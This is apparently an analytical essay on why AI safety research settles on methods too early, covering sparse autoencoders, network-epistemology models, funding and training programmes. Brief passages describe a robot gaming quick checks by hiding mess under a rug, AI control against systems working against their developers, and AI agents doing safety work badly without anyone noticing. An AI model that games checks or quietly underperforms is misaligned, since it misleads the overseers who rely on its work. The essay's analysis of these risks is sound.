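| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Training models to report on their own processing | Medium |
| Automated | Analyse models on a large scale | Circuit discovery, SAEs, AI agents | Short |

Only one orientation has SAEs among its main tools. The categories overlap, and someone else might draw them differently, but the subfield would have been hard to describe this way in mid-2024.

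Some newer methods try to repair SAEs. Miller and colleagues train a language model together with its SAE and force the feature directions to be at right angles. Each activation can then be described in terms of the features in only one way, which removes a likely cause of the instability between runs. But this training changes the model, so the method doesn't help someone who wants to understand a model as it is.

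Others bypass dictionaries and train a language model to describe activations in words, as Anthropic did with its natural language autoencoders. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the describing model may make things up. Researchers compared these tools with simple alternatives sooner than they had with sparse autoencoders. In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues found that AI agents given tools for reading activations were no better at predicting what a model would do in changed circumstances than agents that saw only transcripts. Li and colleagues showed that a system can pass standard tests of such tools without looking at the activations.

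### Judging the charge

One part of the charge of premature lock-in, that researchers concentrated on one approach, is largely true. Three leading companies put major effort into SAEs at about the same time, though plenty of work on probes and circuits continued elsewhere.

The charge that researchers gave the alternatives to SAEs no fair test is only partly true. Before choosing SAEs, Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on other ways to get neurons or features with single meanings. They tried training models in which very few neurons were active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. They worked out why with a toy case in which a single on/off neuron helps predict what follows four equally common inputs. The average prediction error is about 0.82 if the neuron responds to one input and 0.69 if it responds to two, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.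 They also tried several older dictionary learning methods, but preferred SAEs, partly because they could train SAEs on far more data.

SAE research lacked a comparison with simple methods on useful tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted in February 2025 that there were surprisingly few negative results, and that the positive ones each studied a single example, with comparisons of varying quality. Probes were old and well understood by then, and Saphra and Wiegreffe had pointed out in 2024 that SAEs inherit many of the known problems with probes. A researcher who knew the NLP literature would have had good reason to run the comparison earlier.

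DeepMind's test could not have happened much earlier on a large scale, however, because it used Gemma Scope, which came out only in 2024. Somebody had to invest heavily in SAEs before anyone could find out that they were worse than probes at this task. Part of the rush was therefore necessary for a fair test, but one good set of dictionaries would have been enough, without a long competition over reconstruction error.

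The weakest part of the charge is the claim that researchers stayed with SAEs because switching was hard. Rajamanoharan led the work on two of the main SAE designs, and he was also one of the two lead authors on the post announcing the retreat. People who have put that much work into a method do not usually give it up in public after 17 months. By comparison, researchers on adversarial examples kept working on the same small pixel changes for years after Gilmer and colleagues questioned their relevance.

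But a salaried team at a large company can change direction more easily than a doctoral student whose thesis is about SAEs, so DeepMind's retreat is weak evidence of how hard it was for everyone else to do the same. DeepMind itself released a second set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025. This may have been a sensible way to support the discovery work that everyone still thought worthwhile, or DeepMind may have just been continuing what it had already started.

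The 17 months is also only the time one team took to change its mind. Someone could check whether other teams were stuck by counting how many SAE papers published after March 2025 compared the method with a linear probe or a well-written prompt. If most did, the subfield corrected itself quickly. On present evidence, researchers concentrated on SAEs too early and measured the wrong thing for about a year, but they were not locked in.

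## Why a community settles too early or never settles

Most researchers who took up sparse autoencoders had sensible reasons. A group of sensible people can still settle on the worse of two methods, and philosophers and economists have built simple models of how this happens. Some of these models also show how a community can stay divided however much evidence it collects.

### Zollman's model of two methods

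The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagined medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one. He took the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works as follows:

1. Everyone knows how often the old treatment works, say half the time. The new one works either a little more often, with probability 0.5 + f, or a little less often, with probability 0.5 − f. Nobody knows which.
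2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief p that the new treatment is better. Those whose p is above 0.5 test it on n patients, and the others use the old treatment.
3. All researchers update p using their own results and those of their neighbours, meaning the people they are in contact with.
4. They choose again, and so on, until everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

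The update in step 3 follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). If s of the n patients recover with the new treatment,

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + f)/(0.5 − f))^(2s − n).

The odds that the new treatment is better rise if more than half the patients who receive it recover, and fall if fewer do. Results from the old treatment leave the odds unchanged, because everyone already knows how well it works. So if everyone stops testing the new treatment, they can't find out that dropping it was a mistake.

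Zollman gives an example with four researchers in which the new treatment is better than the old one. A and B use the old treatment, while C and D test the new one and are both unlucky. Each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. The table gives each researcher's p before and after, first if all four share their results and then if C and D do not hear from each other.

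| Researcher | Before | Everyone shares | C and D not in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone shares, all four end up with beliefs below 0.5 and abandon the better treatment for good. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If C and D are not in contact, D keeps testing the new treatment. If D's next result is also bad, D gives up too. But if D gets three good results in a row, B's belief climbs to 0.59 and B starts testing the new treatment as well.

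Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each network 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a circle, each in contact with only two others, found the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from each other, but took much longer. When he tried every network of up to six people, four of the five most reliable ones had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two. The fastest networks had all or nearly all the possible links.

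In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman also varied how strongly researchers held their initial opinions. Stubbornness helped a fully connected group because its members kept testing different methods for longer. But stubborn researchers with few contacts often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A community therefore needs disagreement that lasts long enough to test the rival methods and then ends, which Zollman called "transient diversity".

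### The stomach ulcer story

Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. On the usual account, his study led doctors to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was mostly right.

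Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, checked this account by searching papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four of 162 mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The bacterial idea had therefore lost nearly all its support before Palmer published. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid treated ulcers fairly well. The search covered only papers in English, but it would have to have missed a lot of papers for the usual account to hold.

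Radomski and colleagues also object more generally that a result everyone hears about reaches more people who might spot its flaws. An earlier study that Palmer cited had already pointed out the problem with the stain. They doubt that anyone will easily find a better example, because a community that hears strong evidence against a good theory usually splits over it. The model may still describe something that could happen, but its best historical example no longer supports it.

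### How narrow the effect is

In Zollman's simulations, the better method succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested larger differences, with ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round. When the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, the circle was less than two percentage points more reliable than the fully connected group. At 52.5 percent, the circle had no advantage.

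Misleading results become much less likely as the difference between two methods' success rates grows. A method with a true success rate of 50.1 percent gets fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials about 46 percent of the time, which makes it look worse than a method that succeeds half the time. With a true rate of 52.5 percent, this happens only about 5 percent of the time.

Large groups gain little accuracy from fewer links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The circle was always right but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long, which few communities would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

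Fewer links therefore help only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the methods are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to withhold data when data are scarce. They would rather have some researchers keep testing both methods, or have the community agree on how much data it needs before dropping one. These seem much better remedies. But Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that people may do too little testing of methods they think inferior, because the individual bears the loss while everyone else benefits. He accepts that diversity matters only for hard problems. Laboratory experiments with small groups are broadly consistent with this, although many of the models' predictions remain untested.

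*Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) offers some related evidence from real research. It used data from large automated experiments to estimate how well tens of thousands of biomedical claims would replicate, and its main finding is the one in its title. In Zollman's model, every experiment is independent and the harm comes only from everyone hearing about the same ones. Researchers in a real centralised community may also share collaborators and methods, and so repeat each other's errors, which could also explain the finding.

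Many AI safety subfields are small and have little data, so they may well fall within the narrow range. But the model also assumes that everyone recognises a success. When researchers measure the wrong thing, as they did for a while with sparse autoencoders, changing how much contact they have with each other would not correct the mistake.

### Arthur's increasing returns

People can also get stuck with a method without anyone making a mistake. The economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track gauges, which are more useful to a railway when connecting lines use the same one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) studied what happens when each adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to the next.

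In the simplest case, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For someone who prefers A,

value of A = a + r·n_A

value of B = b + r·n_B.

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, r is what each one adds, and a is larger than b. This person will nevertheless choose B if

n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

Suppose newcomers to a field choose between two software libraries. Each newcomer values the library they prefer at 10 and the other at 5, and every existing user of a library adds 0.5 to its value by writing tutorials and fixing bugs. Once one library is 11 users ahead, every later newcomer chooses it. If people arrive in random order, this takes 121 arrivals on average. If each user adds 1 instead, a lead of six is enough, and the average falls to 36 arrivals. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with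 increasing returns*, a guide to a computer version of the model, notes that Arthur proved such lock-in must eventually happen, and that the order of arrivals can decide which technology wins.

Lock-in does no harm if the two libraries are equally good, and having one standard may even help. Lock-in is harmful if the losing library would have become the better one with as many users. Publishing a fairer comparison may not solve this, because the popular library can still be the best choice for each newcomer today. Making results and code easy to transfer between the two would help more.

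Arthur's model fits the fixed limit on pixel changes in adversarial examples quite well, since each paper that used the limit added results for later papers to compare with. But adopters in his model choose only once, while researchers can choose again with each project, as phage biologists did when many of them moved from T2 to T4. Lock-in is therefore probably less permanent in research than in his model, especially where switching takes only a few weeks of learning new software.

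### Kitcher's argument about credit

If researchers have the same evidence and want only to work on the theory most likely to be true, they will all choose the same one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can spread them out. Someone who joins a crowded approach is less likely to be the one who makes the discovery, so a less promising approach with fewer people may offer a better chance of credit.

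Let p₁(n₁) be the chance that the first approach succeeds if n₁ people work on it, and p₂(n₂) the same for the second. If everyone on an approach is equally likely to get the credit, people will move until

p₁(n₁)/n₁ = p₂(n₂)/n₂.

The community as a whole would do best by maximising p₁(n₁) + p₂(n₂), assuming that only one of the approaches can be right.

For example, suppose there are 100 researchers, and the first of two approaches has an 80 percent chance of being the right one. If n people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability n/(n + 20), so each extra person adds less than the one before. If everyone works on the first approach, each has a 0.67 percent chance of getting the credit. The first person to leave for the second approach has a 0.95 percent chance, so some will leave.

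| What researchers do | First approach | Second approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the likelier approach | 100 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Each seeks credit | 92 | 8 | 71.4% |
| Best division for the community | 73 | 27 | 74.3% |

In this example, credit draws some people to the second approach, but that approach still has fewer than a third of the people it should have.

Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it, which is a strong assumption for a young field. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changed the results qualitatively, according to Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) says that institutions also affect how researchers divide themselves among methods, so the division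 does not have to depend on credit alone.

The argument also depends on the smaller approach offering some credit. Agent foundations was uncrowded for years, but its researchers had hardly anywhere to publish. In Kitcher's terms, the prize was smaller, so having fewer rivals did not make the field attractive.

### Whitley's two variables

In a 1984 book, the sociologist Richard Whitley gave an account of fragmentation that compares scientific fields on two variables, mutual dependence and task uncertainty. Mutual dependence is high if researchers have to use each other's results and convince each other that their work matters. Task uncertainty is high if they disagree about which problems are important or cannot predict and interpret the results of their methods.

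A field is most likely to fragment when dependence is low and uncertainty is high. Researchers then have no agreed way to settle a dispute and can build careers without settling it. Whitley called such a field a "fragmented adhocracy".

Vakkari (2024), in *What characterizes LIS as a fragmenting discipline?*, applied Whitley's scheme to library and information science. The discipline as a whole and its research on how people look for information are both fragmented adhocracies. But its work on search technology and on measuring scientific publications is a "technologically integrated bureaucracy", in which common techniques hold researchers together. One discipline can contain both kinds of field, which is a good reason to apply the scheme to subfields rather than to AI safety as a whole.

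The agreement on seven phages made measurements comparable between laboratories, which increased dependence and reduced uncertainty. The alignment agendas of 2021–2023 had low dependence and high uncertainty. The two interpretability communities shared many techniques, but each had its own meetings and audience, so neither had to convince the other. Low dependence seems to explain their split better than high uncertainty does.

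The scheme becomes circular if someone measures dependence by counting citations between groups and then uses that measure to explain why the groups do not cite each other. It also leaves open how a divided community behaves once its members meet, and more contact would not necessarily reunite it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models researchers who prefer to do what their neighbours do, and finds that groups can stay permanently split in both belief and practice. Other models in Zollman's review give a similar result when people trust their own group and discount everyone else.

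### Leading papers in large fields

Size alone can also make a field harder to change. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers a year, citations concentrate more on already well-known papers, and the list of leading papers changes less. New papers become less likely to disrupt existing work, and the few that become highly cited rarely do so by gradually attracting attention.

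Chu and Evans measured turnover by comparing the ranks of a subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. If d is the change in a paper's rank and there are m papers,

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the order has not changed, and a value near 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. If the top two of five papers swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

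According to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), Chu and Evans suggest that this happens because researchers facing too many papers judge new work by how it compares with existing paradigms instead of on its own merits, and truly novel ideas struggle to get noticed. This is plausible, but a field's age could also explain the pattern. A small field may try several directions, find a good one and then grow because of it, in which case a stable list of leading papers would be a sign of a healthy paradigm. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot rule this out. Some old papers also stay among the most cited because people cite them out of habit, as phage researchers did with Adams's chapter on methods.

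### Is AI research narrowing?

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026) checked whether the topics of papers were narrowing by measuring how different the terms in pairs of papers were and averaging the result for each discipline. Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at an almost constant rate, as the discipline converged on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Health and life sciences also seemed to narrow after 2022, but much of the apparent narrowing came from stock phrases. Filtering out 105 of them brought the trend closer to those in physics and mathematics.

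The steady fall in diversity within computer science suggests that language models did not start the decline by changing how people write papers. But it does not show that AI research is narrowing. If computer scientists leave databases and graphics for AI, the discipline becomes less diverse even if AI becomes more so. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety, agents and reasoning with several kinds of data were growing as topics, while machine translation and graph-based methods had levelled off. Measuring diversity within AI safety would take a separate study.

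### Tests on AI safety

Researchers could check several of these ideas on AI safety, mostly with public data.

| Theory | What it predicts | Data to use |
|---|---|---|
| Zollman | Closely linked groups drop a method together after an early bad result | Citations, and the methods each group used before and after |
| Arthur | Newcomers prefer tools that already have many users | Software and models used in each author's first paper |
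| Kitcher | People move to approaches that offer more credit per person | Authors, citations and prizes for each approach |
| Whitley | Groups cite each other least if they share few tools and disagree about standards | Shared code, reviewers' scores and citations between groups |
| Chu and Evans | The leading papers change less as a field grows | Reference lists from each year |

The last test is the easiest to start on. Mechanistic interpretability has grown so much since 2021 that it should have enough references to rank the leading papers in each recent year. To separate the effect of size from that of age, researchers could compare mechanistic interpretability with subfields that grew more slowly over the same period. They would also have to add forum posts by hand. Even then, a few hundred papers a year may be too few to cause the overload that Chu and Evans describe.

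The free sparse autoencoder dictionaries released for Gemma 2 in 2024 offer a test of Arthur's idea. If shared tools attract users, interpretability researchers should have moved to Gemma 2 from similar models that had no dictionaries. Researchers could also have moved because Gemma 2 was new, so the comparison should include researchers outside interpretability, who had no use for the dictionaries. Xue and colleagues built a database of which models and datasets papers use, which might save some of the data collection.

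Researchers could test Whitley's account with the reviews that the ICLR conference publishes. If reviewers' scores for the same paper differ more in one subfield than in another, researchers in the first subfield probably agree less about standards. This measure does not depend on citations, so it would avoid the circularity.

Zollman's model is the hardest to test, because nobody knows which alignment methods will turn out to be better. The adversarial examples subfield is probably the best place to try, since later attacks showed which defences had failed. Researchers could look for defences that people dropped after a bad early result but that did well when retested. If there are hardly any, early bad luck has probably not held that subfield back much.

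## What keeps a subfield going: money, training and employers

A field's share of research usually falls eventually as newer fields grow. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, using the subject tags that authors had chosen for about 1.46 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2018. They calculated each tag's share of all the papers posted each year, because the total doubled about every six years and raw counts would have made almost any field appear to be growing.

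In a typical field, the share rises quickly, reaches a peak and then falls more slowly. If t is the number of years since the field's first paper, the share follows

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

Here α is the time of the peak and β sets the width of the curve. The share is about half its highest value β years before the peak and still 69 percent of that value β years after.

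A field's share of arXiv papers can fall while the field is still growing. If β is six years, then six years after its peak the share has dropped to 69 percent of its highest value. But the number of papers posted to arXiv each year has doubled by then, so the field's authors are posting about 38 percent more papers than at the peak.

The curve fitted 66 of 72 fields well. Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields but left out those with less than ten years of data, more than one peak, or a peak within three years of either end of the data. This excluded fields that were still rising, so the result describes how fields decline but doesn't show how many do.

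The people in a field also change. The table compares the earliest and latest of five stages.

| Average | Earliest stage | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields an author works in over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Share of an author's papers already written | 8% | 60% |

Small teams with broad interests start fields, and larger, more specialised teams take them over. The figures for authors are biased because they cover only people with an ORCID, an identification number that researchers could first register for in 2012. Someone who helped start a field in 1995 is in the sample only if they were still active many years later, so founders' careers look unusually long. The figures for team size don't have this problem, but teams have grown throughout science, so some of the increase may be unrelated to a field's age.

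Larger teams need more money for salaries and a steady supply of trained people, so a mature subfield depends on funders and employers much more than its founders did.

### How many people work on AI safety

A September 2025 count found 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. Another 45 organisations, with about 489 staff, worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Since 2010 the number of technical organisations had grown by about 24 percent a year and their staff by 21 percent, so staff numbers doubled every 3.6 years.

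These figures are rough. One person found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and it misses many academics who work on safety without calling it that. It also has only one staff figure for each organisation, so the growth curve apparently shows Google DeepMind with as many safety researchers in 2010 as in 2025. This would make the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

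The jobs on the list are unevenly spread. Ten organisations classed under interpretability had 122 staff, 69 of them at Anthropic and Goodfire, though some of Anthropic's 40 probably did other safety work. Agent foundations had eight people left, at three small groups.

### When the money arrived

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, foundings and well-known papers. It gives a source for each event and sorts the events into 18 research directions. Its compiler estimated interest in each direction by searching arXiv, and the yearly counts of mechanistic interpretability papers also come from searching arXiv. The compiler searched for events in recent years much more thoroughly than in early ones, so the number of events recorded in a year is a poor measure of that year's activity.

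The genealogy lists 79 grants and funding programmes worth $764 million. About $415 million came from philanthropists, including $177 million from Open Philanthropy, and $339 million came from governments, mostly since 2023. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This may be true of new money, but the comparison overstates government funding relative to philanthropy, because several government figures are announced budgets while most philanthropic figures are grants to named recipients. Open Philanthropy's own annual totals also add up to about $304 million, far more than the $177 million in itemised grants.

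Money and papers seldom arrived together. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, before Redwood formally set out its agenda on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, faster than the number of papers. Interpretability, by contrast, had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants at the field's average rate of papers per dollar.

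Some of this mismatch comes from how the genealogy measures things. Researchers need time to turn a grant into papers, and they may work on a subject for years before agreeing on a searchable name. People who work on governance also write briefings and draft laws, which don't appear on arXiv.

The figure for interpretability is especially misleading because it compares the papers with only $1.04 million in grants and leaves out what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own teams. If Anthropic's 40 researchers cost $250,000 each, that alone would be $10 million a year. The genealogy also counts venture capital separately, including the $50 million Goodfire raised. Adding these two sums would multiply the total by almost 60, enough to turn the surplus of papers into a shortage. Company spending is missing for other directions too, so nobody can tell from these data whether interpretability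 is short of money.

### Rising, absorbed and faded

The compiler judges that interpretability, AI control and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) are rising, while learning from human preferences was absorbed into ordinary machine learning. The compiler considers agent foundations to have faded, along with the broad philosophical study of global risks that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute led until it closed in 2024.

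Calling agent foundations "faded" may be too final. Much of the work appeared on forums and under other names, so an arXiv search finds little of it. The data also end just before Resolution announced the grant that supports its new agent foundations team. A subfield with few people left can apparently revive if someone has kept the work going and a funder returns.

### How a safety problem became standard practice

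In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems that machine-learning researchers could study by experiment. One problem, scalable oversight, is how to train a system when checking its work properly takes too long to do every time. For example, a user might need hours to judge an office-cleaning robot's work well, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. It could pass those by hiding the mess under a rug.

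"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested letting an AI system see its reward on only a small fraction of attempts, an idea one of its authors had already described in an informal online essay. The paper also proposed experiments in order of difficulty. A researcher could start with balancing a pole, move on to Atari games, and then have a person provide the rewards for a task like robot walking.

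Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reached the last of these steps within a year. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting a second or two, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips,

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

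The predicted probability is 73 percent if clip 1 is ahead by 1 and 88 percent if it is ahead by 2. The system then practised getting as much predicted reward as it could, while the person kept comparing new clips.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons between video clips of its behavior. The comparisons took less than an hour, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. It was essential to keep comparing new clips as the system learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points or scoring, so the volleys went on forever.

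*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI later used the method on GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. This made the model more helpful to users than making it 100 times larger would have, and the main training run took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI also found a way to avoid most of the "alignment tax", the loss of ability on other tasks. It therefore had a good commercial reason to use a method that came from safety research.

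Other companies had the same reason, and papers on the method multiplied. But the last event the genealogy lists for it as a separate safety direction is from 2017.

### What was lost on the way

Most of the new work moved away from the original problem. Scalable oversight concerned tasks that people cannot easily judge, but the contractors mostly ranked answers they could judge fairly quickly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that this approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for those problems and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, but researchers elsewhere continued the work.

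It also became easier to forget the 2022 paper's careful account of whose preferences the model learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the requests. The paper does not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. It also reports that the model usually followed harmful instructions, and that it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

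People still argue about whether the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was good for safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on the method. He thought it mattered little commercially, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and he warned against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of about $10 billion would have.

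That figure is only a guess, and OpenAI's models had also learned from the contractors' example answers, so preferences account for only part of the results, good or bad. But a method that is standard throughout the industry is probably commercially important. Adoption by companies kept the technique in use better than any grant could have. It did less to sustain research on the question behind the technique, because companies have a strong reason to fix failures that customers notice but less reason to look for failures that nobody can see.

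### What training programmes produce

Many newcomers to AI safety now train in fellowships outside universities. MATS, one of the largest, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks and gives them $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing. It says that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, that about 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded start-ups. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, worked out the plan for Apollo Research at MATS and found its first staff there.

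The closest thing to an independent check is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covered 647 people from nine fellowships and also found that about 80 percent still worked in AI safety. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the study included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. Its author also judged by eye whether each job counted as AI safety. About 11 percent of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, and about 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

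MATS has been open about some awkward results. In its 2024 survey, it reported three alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them on training new models at Anthropic. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. It also says that alumni named connections and stronger CVs more often than skills, but its own table has research or technical skill first with 32 mentions, followed by stronger CVs with 30 and professional connections with 24. The programme seems to provide all three, but the survey is not enough to rank them.

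None of these figures measures how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made around 120 offers, so it could choose people who were already likely to succeed. MATS could get a much better estimate by comparing the later careers of applicants who only just received an offer with those of applicants at the top of its waiting lists.

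Fellowships may also be training more people than there are jobs for. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that they will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. If technical staff grew by 21 percent from the 620 counted in 2025, there would be only about 130 new posts. The count misses many jobs, and some people do two fellowships in a year, but the gap is still very large. 80,000 Hours says that employers struggle to fill some vacancies even with hundreds of applicants, so the shortage is probably of people with several years of experience, which twelve weeks of training cannot replace.

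Estimates of how many people such programmes bring in can be generous. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and according to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 7,000 people it has reached now have full-time AI safety jobs. That is almost as many as the 2025 count for the whole field. Either that count left out a great many people, or BlueDot uses a much broader definition of an AI safety job.

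### Who chooses the topics

Employers influence what newcomers study before hiring them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what skills they wanted. Many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and fellows apply to work with a particular mentor. This makes fellows more likely to find jobs, but it also passes the employers' current interests on to the next generation of researchers.

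MATS's selection formula for experimental research also favors applicants whose experience is close to the mentors' topics. Research skills make up half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from those topics, so even someone with full marks would lose 20 points out of 100. The rule probably selects people who can be productive within 12 weeks, but it would have worked against the physicists who made up about half of the phage group's early recruits.

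A single funder can also change a field quickly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $43 million to technical AI safety, including one $30 million grant to OpenAI. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $19 million to AI safety in half of 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money.

Investors have narrower interests than charities. Of the $268 million in venture capital that the genealogy lists, 81 percent went to four companies that protect AI systems from attack, a service they can sell. Governments have shown a similar interest in security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and much of the new public money went to evaluations. But the institute's Alignment Project also funds theoretical research with no obvious buyer.

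Having more kinds of funder should make the field less dependent on any one of them. This helps less if they all want to fund the same topics, or if one funder's money passes through several organisations. OpenAI, for instance, is one of the contributors to the Alignment Project. The best test would be to check whether researchers who lost their FTX grants changed topics to suit their next funder, but nobody seems to have done this.

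### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. Chen and colleagues found that AI agents beat experienced researchers on alignment problems with a clear measure of success. This could keep a subfield productive even when it has few people or little money. It also favours subfields that have a benchmark over those that still need better definitions.

AI systems deserve less trust on work that nobody can easily check. If a model does a task badly and nobody notices, researchers could mistake its poor work for evidence against their approach. In Zollman's simulations, a community can abandon a better method after a few unlucky results. Bad luck varies between laboratories, but laboratories that use the same model could all get the same misleading result. Repeating important experiments with a different model, or with people doing the work, would help catch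 such errors.
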